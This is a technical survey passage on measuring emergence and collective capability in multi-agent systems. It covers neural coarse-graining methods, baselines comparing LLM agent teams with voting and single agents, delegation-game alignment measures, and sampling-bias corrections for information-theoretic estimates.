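The search's main failure is that it can return pure noise, because it minimises dependence and does not reward prediction. With identical agents that never interact, its criterion does not favour any weighted sum over another. Even if the variable also had to predict itself well, the mean of the ten agents would still qualify.

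### Learning a coarse-graining with neural networks

A neural network can search for summaries that are not weighted sums. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (Zhang and Liu, 2022) describes one such network, called NIS. It takes a record of the micro-level state, with p numbers for each time step, and produces a coarse-graining to q numbers, a rule for how those q numbers change, and an estimate of the gain in EI.

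The network works in four steps:

1. Convert the p numbers into p new ones with an *invertible* map, meaning one that can be run backwards without losing anything.
2. Keep q of the new numbers and discard the rest.
3. Predict the next values of the q numbers.
4. Fill the discarded places with random numbers and run the map backwards, which gives a prediction of the next micro-level state.

For two agents with numbers x₁ and x₂, the invertible map could convert them into their average and half their difference. Keeping only the average gives a one-number summary. To return to the micro level, the network would draw a random half-difference, add it to the average to get x₁, and subtract it from the average to get x₂.

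Zhang and Liu train the network to make the final prediction as accurate as possible. This excludes the trivial solution of mapping every state to the same number, which would make the summary easy to predict but useless for predicting the agents. They then repeat the training for each value of q and choose the value with the highest EI divided by q. Dividing by q makes descriptions of different sizes easier to compare, because EI tends to depend on the number of dimensions.

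NIS was tested on three small systems with known answers. In the first, two sensors each recorded the position and velocity of a weight on a spring, with equal and opposite errors. Adding the readings cancels the errors, and NIS recovered the true position and velocity from the four numbers, with the highest score at q = 2. In Hoel's eight-state chain, it grouped the first seven states together and kept the eighth separate. It reduced a network of four on-off nodes from 16 states to four, using the same grouping as Hoel and his co-authors.

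NIS is limited mainly by the size of the data. Zhang and Liu say that it works only on small data sets, because invertible networks are hard to train on large ones. It is also hard to see why the network groups variables as it does.

#### Maximising effective information during training

NIS trains for accuracy and calculates EI only afterwards. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, NIS+, which takes EI into account throughout training. NIS+ gives more weight to examples with rare macro-level states, to imitate an experimenter who sets every state equally often. It also learns to work out the present macro-level state from the next one, which is possible only if different states lead to different results. Training must still keep the error in predicting the micro level below a limit.

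The first test used a standard epidemic model. The researchers took the shares of healthy and infected people, made two copies of each, and added measurement noise. From these four numbers, NIS+ learned the underlying course of the epidemic. It predicted ten steps ahead more accurately than the other networks they tried, even when the training data left out part of the range of possible epidemics.

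However, the "micro level" here consisted of noisy copies of the macro level, with no interaction between agents. The measured gain in EI came from removing this noise, and adding more noise increased the gain slightly, up to a point. A researcher with worse sensors could therefore report more causal emergence in the same system, so the gain is a doubtful measure of what the agents do together.

Yang and colleagues also tried NIS+ on a simulated flock of 16 birds and on brain scans of 830 people watching the same film clip. They reduced each person's scan data to 100 numbers per time step, trained the network on 800 people and tested it on the other 30. The gain in EI was highest when the network summarised the whole brain with a single number, which depended mostly on visual areas.

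A summary with 27 numbers predicted the scans better, but its gain in EI was negative. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have *overfitted*, or learned accidents of the training data. This explanation is not very convincing, because the summary did better on people who were not in the training data, and overfitting normally makes those predictions worse. It seems more likely that the most accurate summary was not the one with the highest average EI.

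#### Maximising Ψ instead

One could also train a network to produce the V with the highest Ψ from the same records, so no one would have to supply V. But this would still have the problem with agents that never interact, because a successful search would find a Ψ at least as high as that of their mean. Training might also favour variables whose Ψ is overestimated because of errors in the estimates of mutual information.

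### A shortcut through singular values

Liu and Zhang describe a 2025 method that avoids searching through possible merges. Like Hoel's shortcut, it takes the transition matrix as input and uses its singular values. It compares the average singular value before and after dropping the smallest ones. In the simplest version, the increase in this average is the degree of emergence.

For the eight-state chain, dropping the six zeros raises the average from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 0.75. This gain indicates that a better description should exist but doesn't identify it. To find one, the method groups states whose rows are similar along the remaining directions. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) extends the approach to systems with continuous states and normally distributed noise.

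The main failure is that a gain does not guarantee a closed description. For the negotiating agents, the singular values are 1.05, 0.92 and 0.06. Dropping the last one raises the average from 0.68 to 0.99, which suggests that two states would be enough. But merging the two states with the most similar rows, "offering" and "repeating", gives "still talking", whose chance of deadlock is misleading. The closure defect therefore needs a separate check. The matrix is also hard to estimate for large groups, because most states may never appear in the log.

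### Finding a variable by chance

The more variables a search considers, the more likely one of them will seem to predict itself by chance. Suppose each of ten agents flips a coin at every step, and a researcher has a log of 100 transitions. The researcher suspects that the parity of some subset of the agents tends to persist, so they check all 1,023 nonempty subsets.

Each parity has a 50% chance of staying the same at any step, but the best of the 1,023 will typically stay the same about 66 times out of 100. A subset picked in advance would have had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of doing at least that well. Because the researcher tried 1,023 subsets, at least one was more likely than not to do so.

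The usual safeguard is to find the best subset in one part of the log, then check it on *held-out data*, which the search never uses. In this example, the subset's parity would persist about half the time in the new data, so the apparent pattern would vanish. This check matters even more with neural networks, because they can choose among infinitely many variables. Liu and Zhang call for independent validation data for this reason, along with estimates of uncertainty.

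The held-out data must not nearly duplicate the rest of the data. If a group changes slowly, neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so a random selection of steps would contain almost the same information as the remaining steps. Holding out complete runs is safer, as is holding out complete people, as in the brain study. If the researcher uses the held-out data to choose between versions of a summary, they must test the chosen version again on data that they didn't use to choose it.

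Testing on held-out data protects against accidental patterns, but not against real patterns that don't come from interaction. The mean of the ten independent agents would predict itself just as well in a new run. To rule out this explanation, the researcher can combine agents from separate runs, as with Ψ, and repeat the whole search on the combined data. Recalculating the score only for the variable found in the original data would be too lenient, because a different variable might score higher in the combined data.

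EI is harder to validate this way. Zhang and Liu calculate it as if the network's inputs were spread evenly over a very large range, much of which the system may never visit. The score can then depend on how the network behaves where there are no data, and testing on held-out records from the same system would not reveal a mistake there.

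## Comparing what a group can achieve with what its members can

To measure a group's capability, a researcher gives the group a set of tasks and compares its score with a *baseline*, the score expected if its members did not interact. The measures described so far don't depend on whether a group's behaviour achieves anything. For example, ten agents whose parity persists have a positive Ψ even if the parity has no use.

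The choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from work by Choi and colleagues, in which five language-model agents answered questions and then debated their answers. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time and the debating group 71.5%. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, about 3 points more than the debate.

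### Members and votes

The weakest baseline is the average member. Suppose one agent answers 90% of questions correctly and four others answer 50%, so the average is 58%. If the group copies its best member, it beats the average by 32 points without any real cooperation.

A researcher who compares the group with its best member has to identify that member with a separate set of questions. If five identical agents each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, the highest of their scores on a 100-question test will be about 75 on average, and the extra 5 points are luck. Using that score as the baseline would understate any gain from working as a group.

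A stricter baseline lets the members answer separately and then takes a vote. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chances are:

- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, and at least one agent is right 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% of the time. Neither figure requires any interaction, so a group that scores 80% after a discussion has done better than its individual members but worse than a majority vote taken without discussion.

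A group can only reach 99.8% if it can pick out the right answer. This is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be run against a set of tests, but hard for most other questions. If the five agents score 95% after a discussion, they have beaten the vote, but on nearly every question at least one of them could have been right without the discussion. It may only have helped them recognise good answers. To show an emergent capability, the researcher needs tasks that the separate agents fail however often they try.

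The 83.7% figure also depends on the agents' errors being independent. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions, and each agent is right 90% of the time on the easy half and 50% of the time on the hard half. Each agent still scores 70% overall, but the vote is right on 99.1% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 74.6% in total. Copies of one language model probably find the same questions hard, so collecting their actual votes is better than calculating the result from their average score.

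A vote can also do worse than a single member. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. A group could beat this vote and still be worse than its average member, so reporting several baselines is safer than relying on the one that is usually strictest.

### One agent with the group's whole budget

Agents that debate use more computing than agents that vote once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers one could buy with the tokens used in a debate. If K agents talk for T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, the number is

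k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a question and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and r = ½, this gives 15 + 2 × 20 × ½ = 35 answers. A vote among five agents would use only a seventh of the debate's budget.

The fairer baseline is one agent that can use the whole budget, either on 35 separate attempts or on a longer line of reasoning. How much the extra budget helps depends on the task. If the errors are independent and each attempt is right 70% of the time, a vote over 35 attempts is right more than 99% of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard questions, the vote is right only 75% of the time.

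Researchers usually cannot match a group and its baseline on tokens, money, time and tool calls all at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore proposes choosing in advance which resources to compare, and applying a different standard to each kind of claim. To show that communication helps, the group must beat a baseline that had at least as much of those resources. A baseline that had no more of them and matched the group is enough to show that communication does not help.

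*PACE* also re-examines nine published studies. They include 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single direct answer and the study also tested repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the team had no lead over repeated sampling. We can't infer from these counts how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

### Cutting communication

A team can beat a single agent with the same budget for reasons other than communication between its members. For example, the members may have different instructions. The most direct way to test whether communication helps is to run the same agents for the same number of turns without letting them communicate.

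To test whether the content of the messages matters, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each one with a placebo, text of the same length about a different question. Deleting the messages would also have shortened what each agent reads. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, debate scored 56.7% on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the placebo version scored 55.0%. A vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens than the debate, though the difference in scores could be due to chance.

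The real messages changed the group's behaviour without clearly improving its score. After the debate, all five agents gave the same wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when the five answers were produced separately.

In a simple model, discussion can help some groups and harm others. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one, and 10% of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. If 70% start out right, 72% are right after one round. If 80% start out right, the share falls to 78%. Over many rounds, both groups approach 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. The model assumes fixed switching rates, but real agents are probably more likely to switch when more of the others disagree with them.

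### When different agents hold different facts

Suppose one agent knows the first two digits of a four-digit door code and another knows the last two. Alone, each has a 1% chance of guessing the code. After exchanging their digits, they can open the door every time. Voting or extra thinking could not achieve this without the exchange, but it is debatable whether the pair has an emergent capability or has only combined facts.

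Measured in bits, combining the two halves of the code looks like accumulation, because each agent holds half of the code's 13.3 bits. The chance of opening the door jumps from 1% to 100% because the door opens only with the full code.

Now suppose that each agent holds a random four-digit number, and the code is the last four digits of their sum. Neither number alone gives any information about the code, so all 13.3 bits are synergistic. Yet the pair's task has hardly changed, since one agent sends its number and the other adds it to its own. Positive synergy therefore doesn't show whether the pair has done more than combine its facts.

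A better test is to give all the facts to one agent. If it does as well as the group, accumulating facts explains the group's success. If the group does better with the same budget, the way its members work together must contribute something else. Accumulation can still matter a great deal. For example, a company that splits a secret among several agents for safety needs to know whether they can reassemble it.

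Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that if all the agents have the same evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer and can only help the agents make better use of the evidence they have. If the evidence is split among them, messages can add information, but the agents still have to share it.

In the *PACE* experiment on split evidence, Llama agents mostly failed to combine their evidence. Groups of five had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw the same four criteria favouring a wrong candidate, plus two of the six criteria favouring the right one. A single agent that saw all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time. After debating, the groups were right 18.2% of the time, which was better than the 1.0% for a vote with nearly the same token budget but worse than the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6%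 of cases.

### Single agents and teams on harder tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. All of the tasks required a series of actions with tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents that debated, agents under a coordinator, and agents that had a coordinator but could also message one another. The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change for two of the teams:

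| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Across all the teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. Debate produced the best results on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%).

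Kim and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to whether the work can be divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft crafting tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. The coordinated team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, which added messages but saved no work.

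About 70% of the coordinated team's gain on financial analysis also appeared when the agents worked independently. The independent agents' answers were joined together without comparison or voting, so a good vote might have accounted for more of the gain. For the same reason, the independent agents' poor results elsewhere are weak evidence against pooling.

The teams and single agents had the same step limit, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Under the rule in *PACE*, the losses are therefore more convincing than the gains. The teams did worse in the Minecraft tasks despite using more tokens, while some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra computation.

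Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is at best a rough guide, because debate raised the score on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%, and coordination lowered it on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored 34.4%. The command-line and software results are less certain, since each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

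#### Matching the tokens used for thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on reasoning tokens, using four models from three families. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace.

With a limit of 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and a single agent 29.0%, though neither had room for useful reasoning. The single agent scored 41.8% to debate's 38.8% with 1,000 tokens, and 42.6% to 42.0% with 10,000. At every limit above 100, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The limit did not cover prompts and final answers, so the tokens the teams used to read one another's messages were not counted. Because the teams had these extra tokens,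 their lack of a lead is stronger evidence against an advantage from working as a team.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, the theorem behind Aaronson's objection to Hoel. It implies that one agent's summary of a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. But this favours a single agent only if it can make good use of everything it reads. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team working in sequence, but the team did better when they replaced 70%. Dividing the work may therefore help when a text is too confusing for one agent to handle at once.

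Their results also show why one failed attempt does not prove that an agent lacks an ability. On 1,175 questions, a sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong, even though every member of the team was the same model. The 72 alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the team had acquired a new capability.

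### Separating capability from alignment

Some tasks have no solo baseline because the outcome always depends on several agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides measures for such cases. In a delegation game, each agent acts for one person, called its principal. A group can do badly because its agents are incompetent, cannot cooperate, or have the wrong goals.

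In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road, and get in each other's way if they choose the same one. The table shows the first car's payoff, then the second's:

| First car's route | Second car takes motorway | Second car takes coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Coast road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does. Two selfish cars will therefore both take it and receive 3 each, though they would average 4 if they took different roads.

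*Individual capability* is how well an agent does for itself, given what the others do:

IC = (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min),

where u is the agent's payoff, and u_min and u_max are the worst and best payoffs it could have obtained. If the second car takes the motorway, the first can get 2 or 3. If it chooses the motorway 80% of the time, it gets 2.8 on average, so its individual capability is 0.8.

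*Collective capability* is how far the agents improve on what selfish play would produce:

CC = (w − w_ε) / (w* − w₀).

Here w is the average payoff the agents achieve and w* is the highest possible average. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no agent could gain by changing its own choice alone. For less capable agents, it is also an equilibrium if no agent could gain more than a limited amount this way. The lowest average payoff in any equilibrium is w₀ if the agents are perfectly rational, and w_ε if they have the individual capabilities measured above.

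For two perfectly rational cars, w₀ and w_ε are both 3, and w* is 4. If the cars always take the motorway, their collective capability is 0. If they arrange to take different roads on half of their trips, their average is 3.5 and their collective capability is 0.5.

The two capabilities require separate observations. When the cars cooperate, the one on the coast road gets 2 although it could get 3 by switching. Someone who saw only these trips might think this car was bad at choosing routes. Sourbut and colleagues therefore estimate capability from records of the agents acting both alone and together. Their method still gives only upper limits, and in simulated games they found capability much harder to estimate than alignment.

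#### Measuring alignment

To measure alignment, one lists an agent's payoffs for all possible outcomes, subtracts their average, and calls the resulting list v. Its length m is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If v̂ and m̂ are the same quantities for the principal, *individual alignment* is

IA = 1 − ½ ‖v̂/m̂ − v/m‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list. This is the version Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments. It is 1 if the agent and its principal have the same preferences and 0 if their preferences are exactly opposed.

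*Collective alignment* compares each agent's preferences with those of the whole group. If V is the sum of the agents' lists and M the sum of their lengths,

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/M) × ‖V/M − vᵢ/mᵢ‖.

For the two cars, this is 0.35. It would be 1 only if some outcome gave both cars their highest payoff, but they cannot both have the motorway to themselves.

Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how much the principals can lose, with separate terms for misaligned agents, individual errors and failure to cooperate. If the passengers want exactly what their cars want, and the cars are individually perfect, only the last term remains:

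loss ≤ (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀).

With no collective capability, the two passengers can lose up to 1 point on average, and they lose that much when both cars take the motorway. A group can therefore do worse than it should even when its agents are excellent and obedient.

#### Goals that do not divide neatly

Altmann and colleagues trace some group failures to the way a designer divides a goal among agents. The designer has a global requirement F*, but gives each agent a local one, F̂ᵢ. Emergence occurs when the group meets all the local requirements but not the global one. In the two-room example, each agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching a target, and observes only its own position and that of its nearest target. Nothing in this setup prompts an agent to make way for the other. Altmann and colleagues recommend changing the rewards or what the agents can observe, so that the local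 requirements match the global one more closely.

Their general test, which compares F(π) with F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N), suits safety requirements but not capability. If a group solves a problem that one member can solve alone and another cannot, the group's success counts as emergent. A test for capability should require that the group succeeds and that no member succeeds alone, so F(π₁) ∨ … ∨ F(π_N) must be false. The door code would pass even this stricter test, so it does not separate emergence from accumulated facts.

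### Measuring a person's ability to work with AI

Riedl and Weidmann studied people who answered questions alone and then with an AI. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time, to estimate one ability for each person working alone and another for the same person working with the AI. Riedl and Rosas describe the results.

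The model with two separate abilities predicted the answers better than one that treated them as the same. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot have been simply delegating to it and copying its correct answers. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve, with a correlation of 0.80.

Riedl and Rosas conclude that the pairs produced synergy. They accept that the AI may sometimes have prompted people to use knowledge they already had, but count this as synergy too, because that knowledge was missing from the people's solo answers. This fits their definition but uses the word broadly. An AI can also give a wrong final answer while supplying one fact the person lacked, as in the door-code example.

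People may also have improved because they had a second attempt. The best evidence against this is that people's skill at understanding what others are thinking predicted their joint ability but not their solo ability. For people with the lowest level of this skill, the estimated benefit of access to the AI was about zero. A second attempt should have helped them too, but the estimate was very uncertain. A group that answered twice without the AI would test this explanation more directly.

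The study also paired people with only one AI system, so the researchers could not separate a person's general ability to work with AI from how well they worked with that system. They would need to pair each person with several systems to tell the two apart.

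## What the comparison costs in computing and data

Scoring a group on a set of tasks takes about as much computation as running the group and its baselines. Comparing two descriptions of the group can take much more, because the number of quantities to estimate grows far faster than the number of agents. Even with enough computing power, the record may be too short to estimate them all.

### How the counts grow

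Ten agents with two states each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. Hoel's transition matrix has a row and a column for each joint state, so it has 1,048,576 entries. Every extra agent doubles the number of joint states and quadruples the number of entries. For 20 agents, the matrix would have over a trillion entries and fill about 9 terabytes.

To be sure of finding the best coarse-graining, one also has to try every way of sorting the joint states into groups. The table compares this number with the number of parts in a full partial information decomposition, for agents with two states each:

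| Agents | Joint states | Ways to group the states | Parts of the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,140 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.5 billion | 166 |
| 5 | 32 | about 10²⁶ | 7,579 |
| 6 | 64 | about 10⁶⁵ | 7,828,352 |

A computer that scored a million groupings per second would need about three hours for four agents and four trillion years for five. A faster search merges two groups at a time, always choosing the merge that gives the highest score. For the 16 states of four agents, it calculates at most 680 scores instead of 10.5 billion, but it can miss a good grouping whose early merges score low.

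The decomposition has so many parts because several combinations of agents may give an observer the same information. With three agents, one part is what an observer can learn either from agent 1 alone or from agents 2 and 3 together. Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Ψ takes much less computation, since ten agents require only 11 mutual informations and each extra agent adds one.

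In Kubík's grammar method, superimposing the agents' solo runs takes the most computation. If each of n agents goes through m states in its solo run, there are mⁿ ways to combine those states. With ten agents, doubling the length of each solo run multiplies the combinations by 1,024. The list of states the group reaches when the agents run together grows slowly, because each step adds at most one new state.

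Luong measured the growth in simulations of birds on a grid, averaging over ten runs:

| Birds | States of the group | Superimposed states | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 0.3 seconds |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 52 minutes |

Because the degree of interaction avoids superimposing solo runs, Luong could simulate 1,024 birds on a 128 × 128 grid in about nine hours. Simulating 128 birds on the same grid took two and a half minutes, although the smaller flock went through more states before repeating itself (7,497 against 4,072). The larger flock took longer at least partly because the rule for avoiding collisions makes every bird check its distance from every other bird.

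### Why short records exaggerate information

Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin for four rounds. The true mutual information between their results is zero, but an estimate based on the observed frequencies has about a two in three chance of being positive. Mutual information cannot be negative, so no underestimates offset these overestimates.

*Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) gives an approximation for this bias that Panzeri and Treves derived. Estimated from N independent samples, the entropy of a variable with b possible values is too low, on average, by about

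(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X). If X has a possible values, the second term requires a separate set of frequencies for each of them, so its error is about a times as large. The difference between the two terms is therefore too high by about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Now take a pair of two-state agents, and use their joint state to predict their joint next state. Both variables have four possible values. From 15 rounds, each with a recorded next round, the bias is

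(3 × 3) / (2 × 15 × 0.693) = 0.43 bits.

The pair could carry at most 2 bits, so two agents flipping coins would appear to have over a fifth of the maximum. The approximation is also too low for such a short record, since averaging over all possible results of 15 independent samples gives 0.53 bits.

Ψ can have the opposite bias, because it subtracts a mutual information term for each agent. If the macro-level variable and ten agents all have two states, each of the 11 terms is too high by 0.048 bits after 15 rounds. One error raises Ψ and ten lower it, so Ψ is too low by 9 × 0.048 = 0.43 bits, and a short record may hide emergence. If the macro-level variable instead has more than 11 states, the error that raises Ψ is larger than the other ten combined, and Ψ is too high.

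The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but agents usually change gradually. Suppose two agents never interact, and each has a number that becomes 0.9 times its old value plus fresh noise every round. If both numbers happen to be high in one round, they will probably still be high in the next, so a coincidence looks like a lasting relationship. A thousand rounds then provide only about as much evidence of a link between the agents as 105 independent samples. Recording the agents more often would add rows to the log but little evidence.

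### Synergy has the largest errors

*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this bias affects each kind of information. For two sources with R states each and a target with S states, the bias in synergy grows in proportion to S × R² / N, while the bias in redundancy grows no faster than S × R / N. Estimating synergy requires the frequency of every combination of both sources and the target, whereas estimating redundancy requires only the frequencies of each source's combinations with the target.

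For the pair observed for 15 rounds, minimum mutual information assigns roughly 0.23 of the 0.43 spurious bits to synergy, 0.08 to redundancy, and the rest to unique information. In some of Lorenz and colleagues' simulations, short records made synergy look larger than redundancy when it was actually smaller.

The errors can be large in real data. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) examined recordings from a visual area of the human brain. Correcting for bias cut the average synergy estimate from 73.4 to 23.6 bits and the total information estimate from 242.2 to 115.1 bits. Without the correction, about two thirds of the reported synergy would have come from having too little data.

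### Correcting the estimates

The simplest remedy is to use fewer *bins*, the ranges that group each agent's possible values. After 150 rounds, the bias for the pair above is 0.04 bits with two bins per agent, but 0.31 bits with three. However, merging values can remove the pattern the researcher is looking for. If an agent signals by choosing odd or even numbers from 1 to 4, sorting them into "low" and "high" erases the signal.

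A researcher can also correct the entropies or the frequencies used to compute them. The Miller–Madow correction adds the expected underestimate to each entropy. Another method, based on Jeffreys' prior, adds half an observation to every possible combination so that none has a frequency of zero. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses both methods, with two bins per agent.

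Adding half-observations can also hide a real effect. Suppose the pair of agents never changes state, and the record has four rounds from each of the four joint states. The pair's present state then predicts its next state perfectly, providing 2 bits of information about it. Adding eight imaginary observations to the 16 real ones lowers the estimate to 0.79 bits.

Lorenz and colleagues recommend estimating the bias from the data. One of their methods repeats the calculation on half and a quarter of the record, then extrapolates to an infinitely long one. In a simplified version, suppose 200 rounds give 0.5 bits and 100 rounds give 0.6. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of rounds, so halving the data doubles it. The added 0.1 bits is therefore about equal to the bias in the full record, and subtracting it leaves about 0.4 bits.

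Their other method randomly shuffles the target values across rounds, which destroys any real information. Any information still measured after shuffling is an estimate of the bias, so they subtract it. The true bias is usually smaller when there is real information, so this method tends to correct too much, while extrapolation corrects too little. A weighted combination of the two gave the most accurate results.

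Both methods work well if N is greater than 4 × S × R². For the pair of two-state agents, whose joint next state has four possible values, this means more than 64 samples. With three bins per agent, the threshold rises to 324. A game that ends after 15 rounds is therefore well short of the recommended length, even with only two bins per agent.

Assuming that the variables follow a normal distribution can reduce the amount of data needed, because the researcher then has to estimate only their variances and correlations. But correlations cannot capture a relationship such as XOR. Lorenz and colleagues found that the version assuming a normal distribution gave extremely low information values for two sets of recordings from individual neurons.

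*A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG and spike train recordings* (2009) uses shuffling differently, to correct an estimate. Among rounds that share a target value, it shuffles each source separately, which makes the sources independent. Adding the entropies of the separate sources then gives their joint entropy accurately, while counting combinations gives it less accurately. The difference between the two results is roughly the error introduced by counting, and the original estimate can be corrected by that amount.

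#### Choosing a null model

After subtracting the average bias, a researcher still needs a null model to test whether the remaining value is due to luck, because the bias in any one record may be above average. They might shuffle the record 999 times and recalculate the measure for each copy. If there is no real effect, the chance that the original value is higher than all 999 is 1 in 1,000. The test multiplies the computing time by 1,000, which matters when each decomposition is slow. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* replaces a slow search with a direct calculation partly for this reason.

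This probability is valid only if the null model keeps everything except the effect being tested. Shuffling individual rounds also removes each agent's persistence, as the ten agents that never interact showed. To keep it, the researcher can shift each agent's whole record by a random number of rounds and recalculate the macro-level variable. But shifting pairs one agent's early rounds with another's late ones, which is a problem if all the agents improve with practice. Combining agents from separate runs avoids this problem because the agents are all at the same stage of the task.

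### Pairs and triplets

Many researchers measure small sets of agents instead of the whole group. The table shows how many sets of each size there are among ten two-state agents. The last column shows roughly how many samples one needs to keep the bias below 0.05 bits when a set predicts a two-state variable:

| Agents in the set | Number of sets | Joint states of each set | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
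| 1 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 45 | 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 | 8 | 100 |
| 5 | 252 | 32 | 450 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 15,000 |

Riedl acknowledges that analysing pairs is "bound to miss synergy of a higher order". For example, if the parity of four agents' states persists, this cannot be detected in any pair or triplet of them.

Averages over pairs can also hide coordination in part of the group. Riedl uses the median synergy of all pairs. In a group of ten where seven agents coordinate and three ignore everyone, only 21 of the 45 pairs consist of two coordinating agents, so the median could be zero. Reporting the highest values as well would reveal the seven, but the null model must then use the highest value too, as with any search.

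### O-information

*O-information* summarises the balance between redundancy and synergy in a single number. For n agents,

O = (n − 2) H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)],

where X is the joint state and X₋ⱼ is the joint state of everyone except agent j. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

If three agents always share the same random bit, each agent, each pair and the whole group have 1 bit of entropy, so O = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. If instead each agent's bit is random but the number of ones is always even, each agent has 1 bit of entropy, while each pair and the whole group have 2 bits, so O = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

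If a group contains both trios, the two values cancel and O is zero. O would also be zero for six agents flipping coins, so a zero cannot distinguish a group with a lot of structure from a group with none. O is zero too for the ten agents whose parity tends to persist, because their bits are independent at any one moment. Detecting the persistence would require adding their next states as variables.

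Calculating O-information for ten agents requires 21 entropies, whereas a full decomposition for six agents has millions of parts. But most of these entropies involve nine or ten agents, which have 512 or 1,024 joint states if each agent has two states. O-information therefore requires much less computing than a full decomposition but nearly as much data, unless the researcher assumes a simple distribution.

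### Partial corrections of Ψ

Sas and colleagues' corrections to Ψ let the researcher choose how much computing to do. For ten agents, the first correction requires one estimate of shared information, the second adds ten more, and the third adds another 45, while the complete series requires 1,013 in total. For 100 agents, the first three corrections together require 5,051 estimates, and the complete series would require about 10³⁰.

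Sas and colleagues argue that these estimates need relatively little data, because each concerns information that single agents carry. With minimum mutual information, the complete series reduces to a simple formula, so there is no computational reason to stop early.

### Singular values

The singular-value methods avoid trying every coarse-graining. Ten agents with two states each have 1,024 joint states, and calculating the singular values of a matrix with that many rows and columns takes roughly a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. But the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of joint states, so 20 such agents would require about a billion times as many.

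*Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) computes singular values directly from recorded movements. The data form a table with a row for each time step and a column for each coordinate of each agent, so the table grows only in proportion to the number of agents. A plot of the singular values from largest to smallest may have a sharp bend, or "knee", where the strong patterns end. The angle of this bend was the most promising of the eight measures the paper compared.

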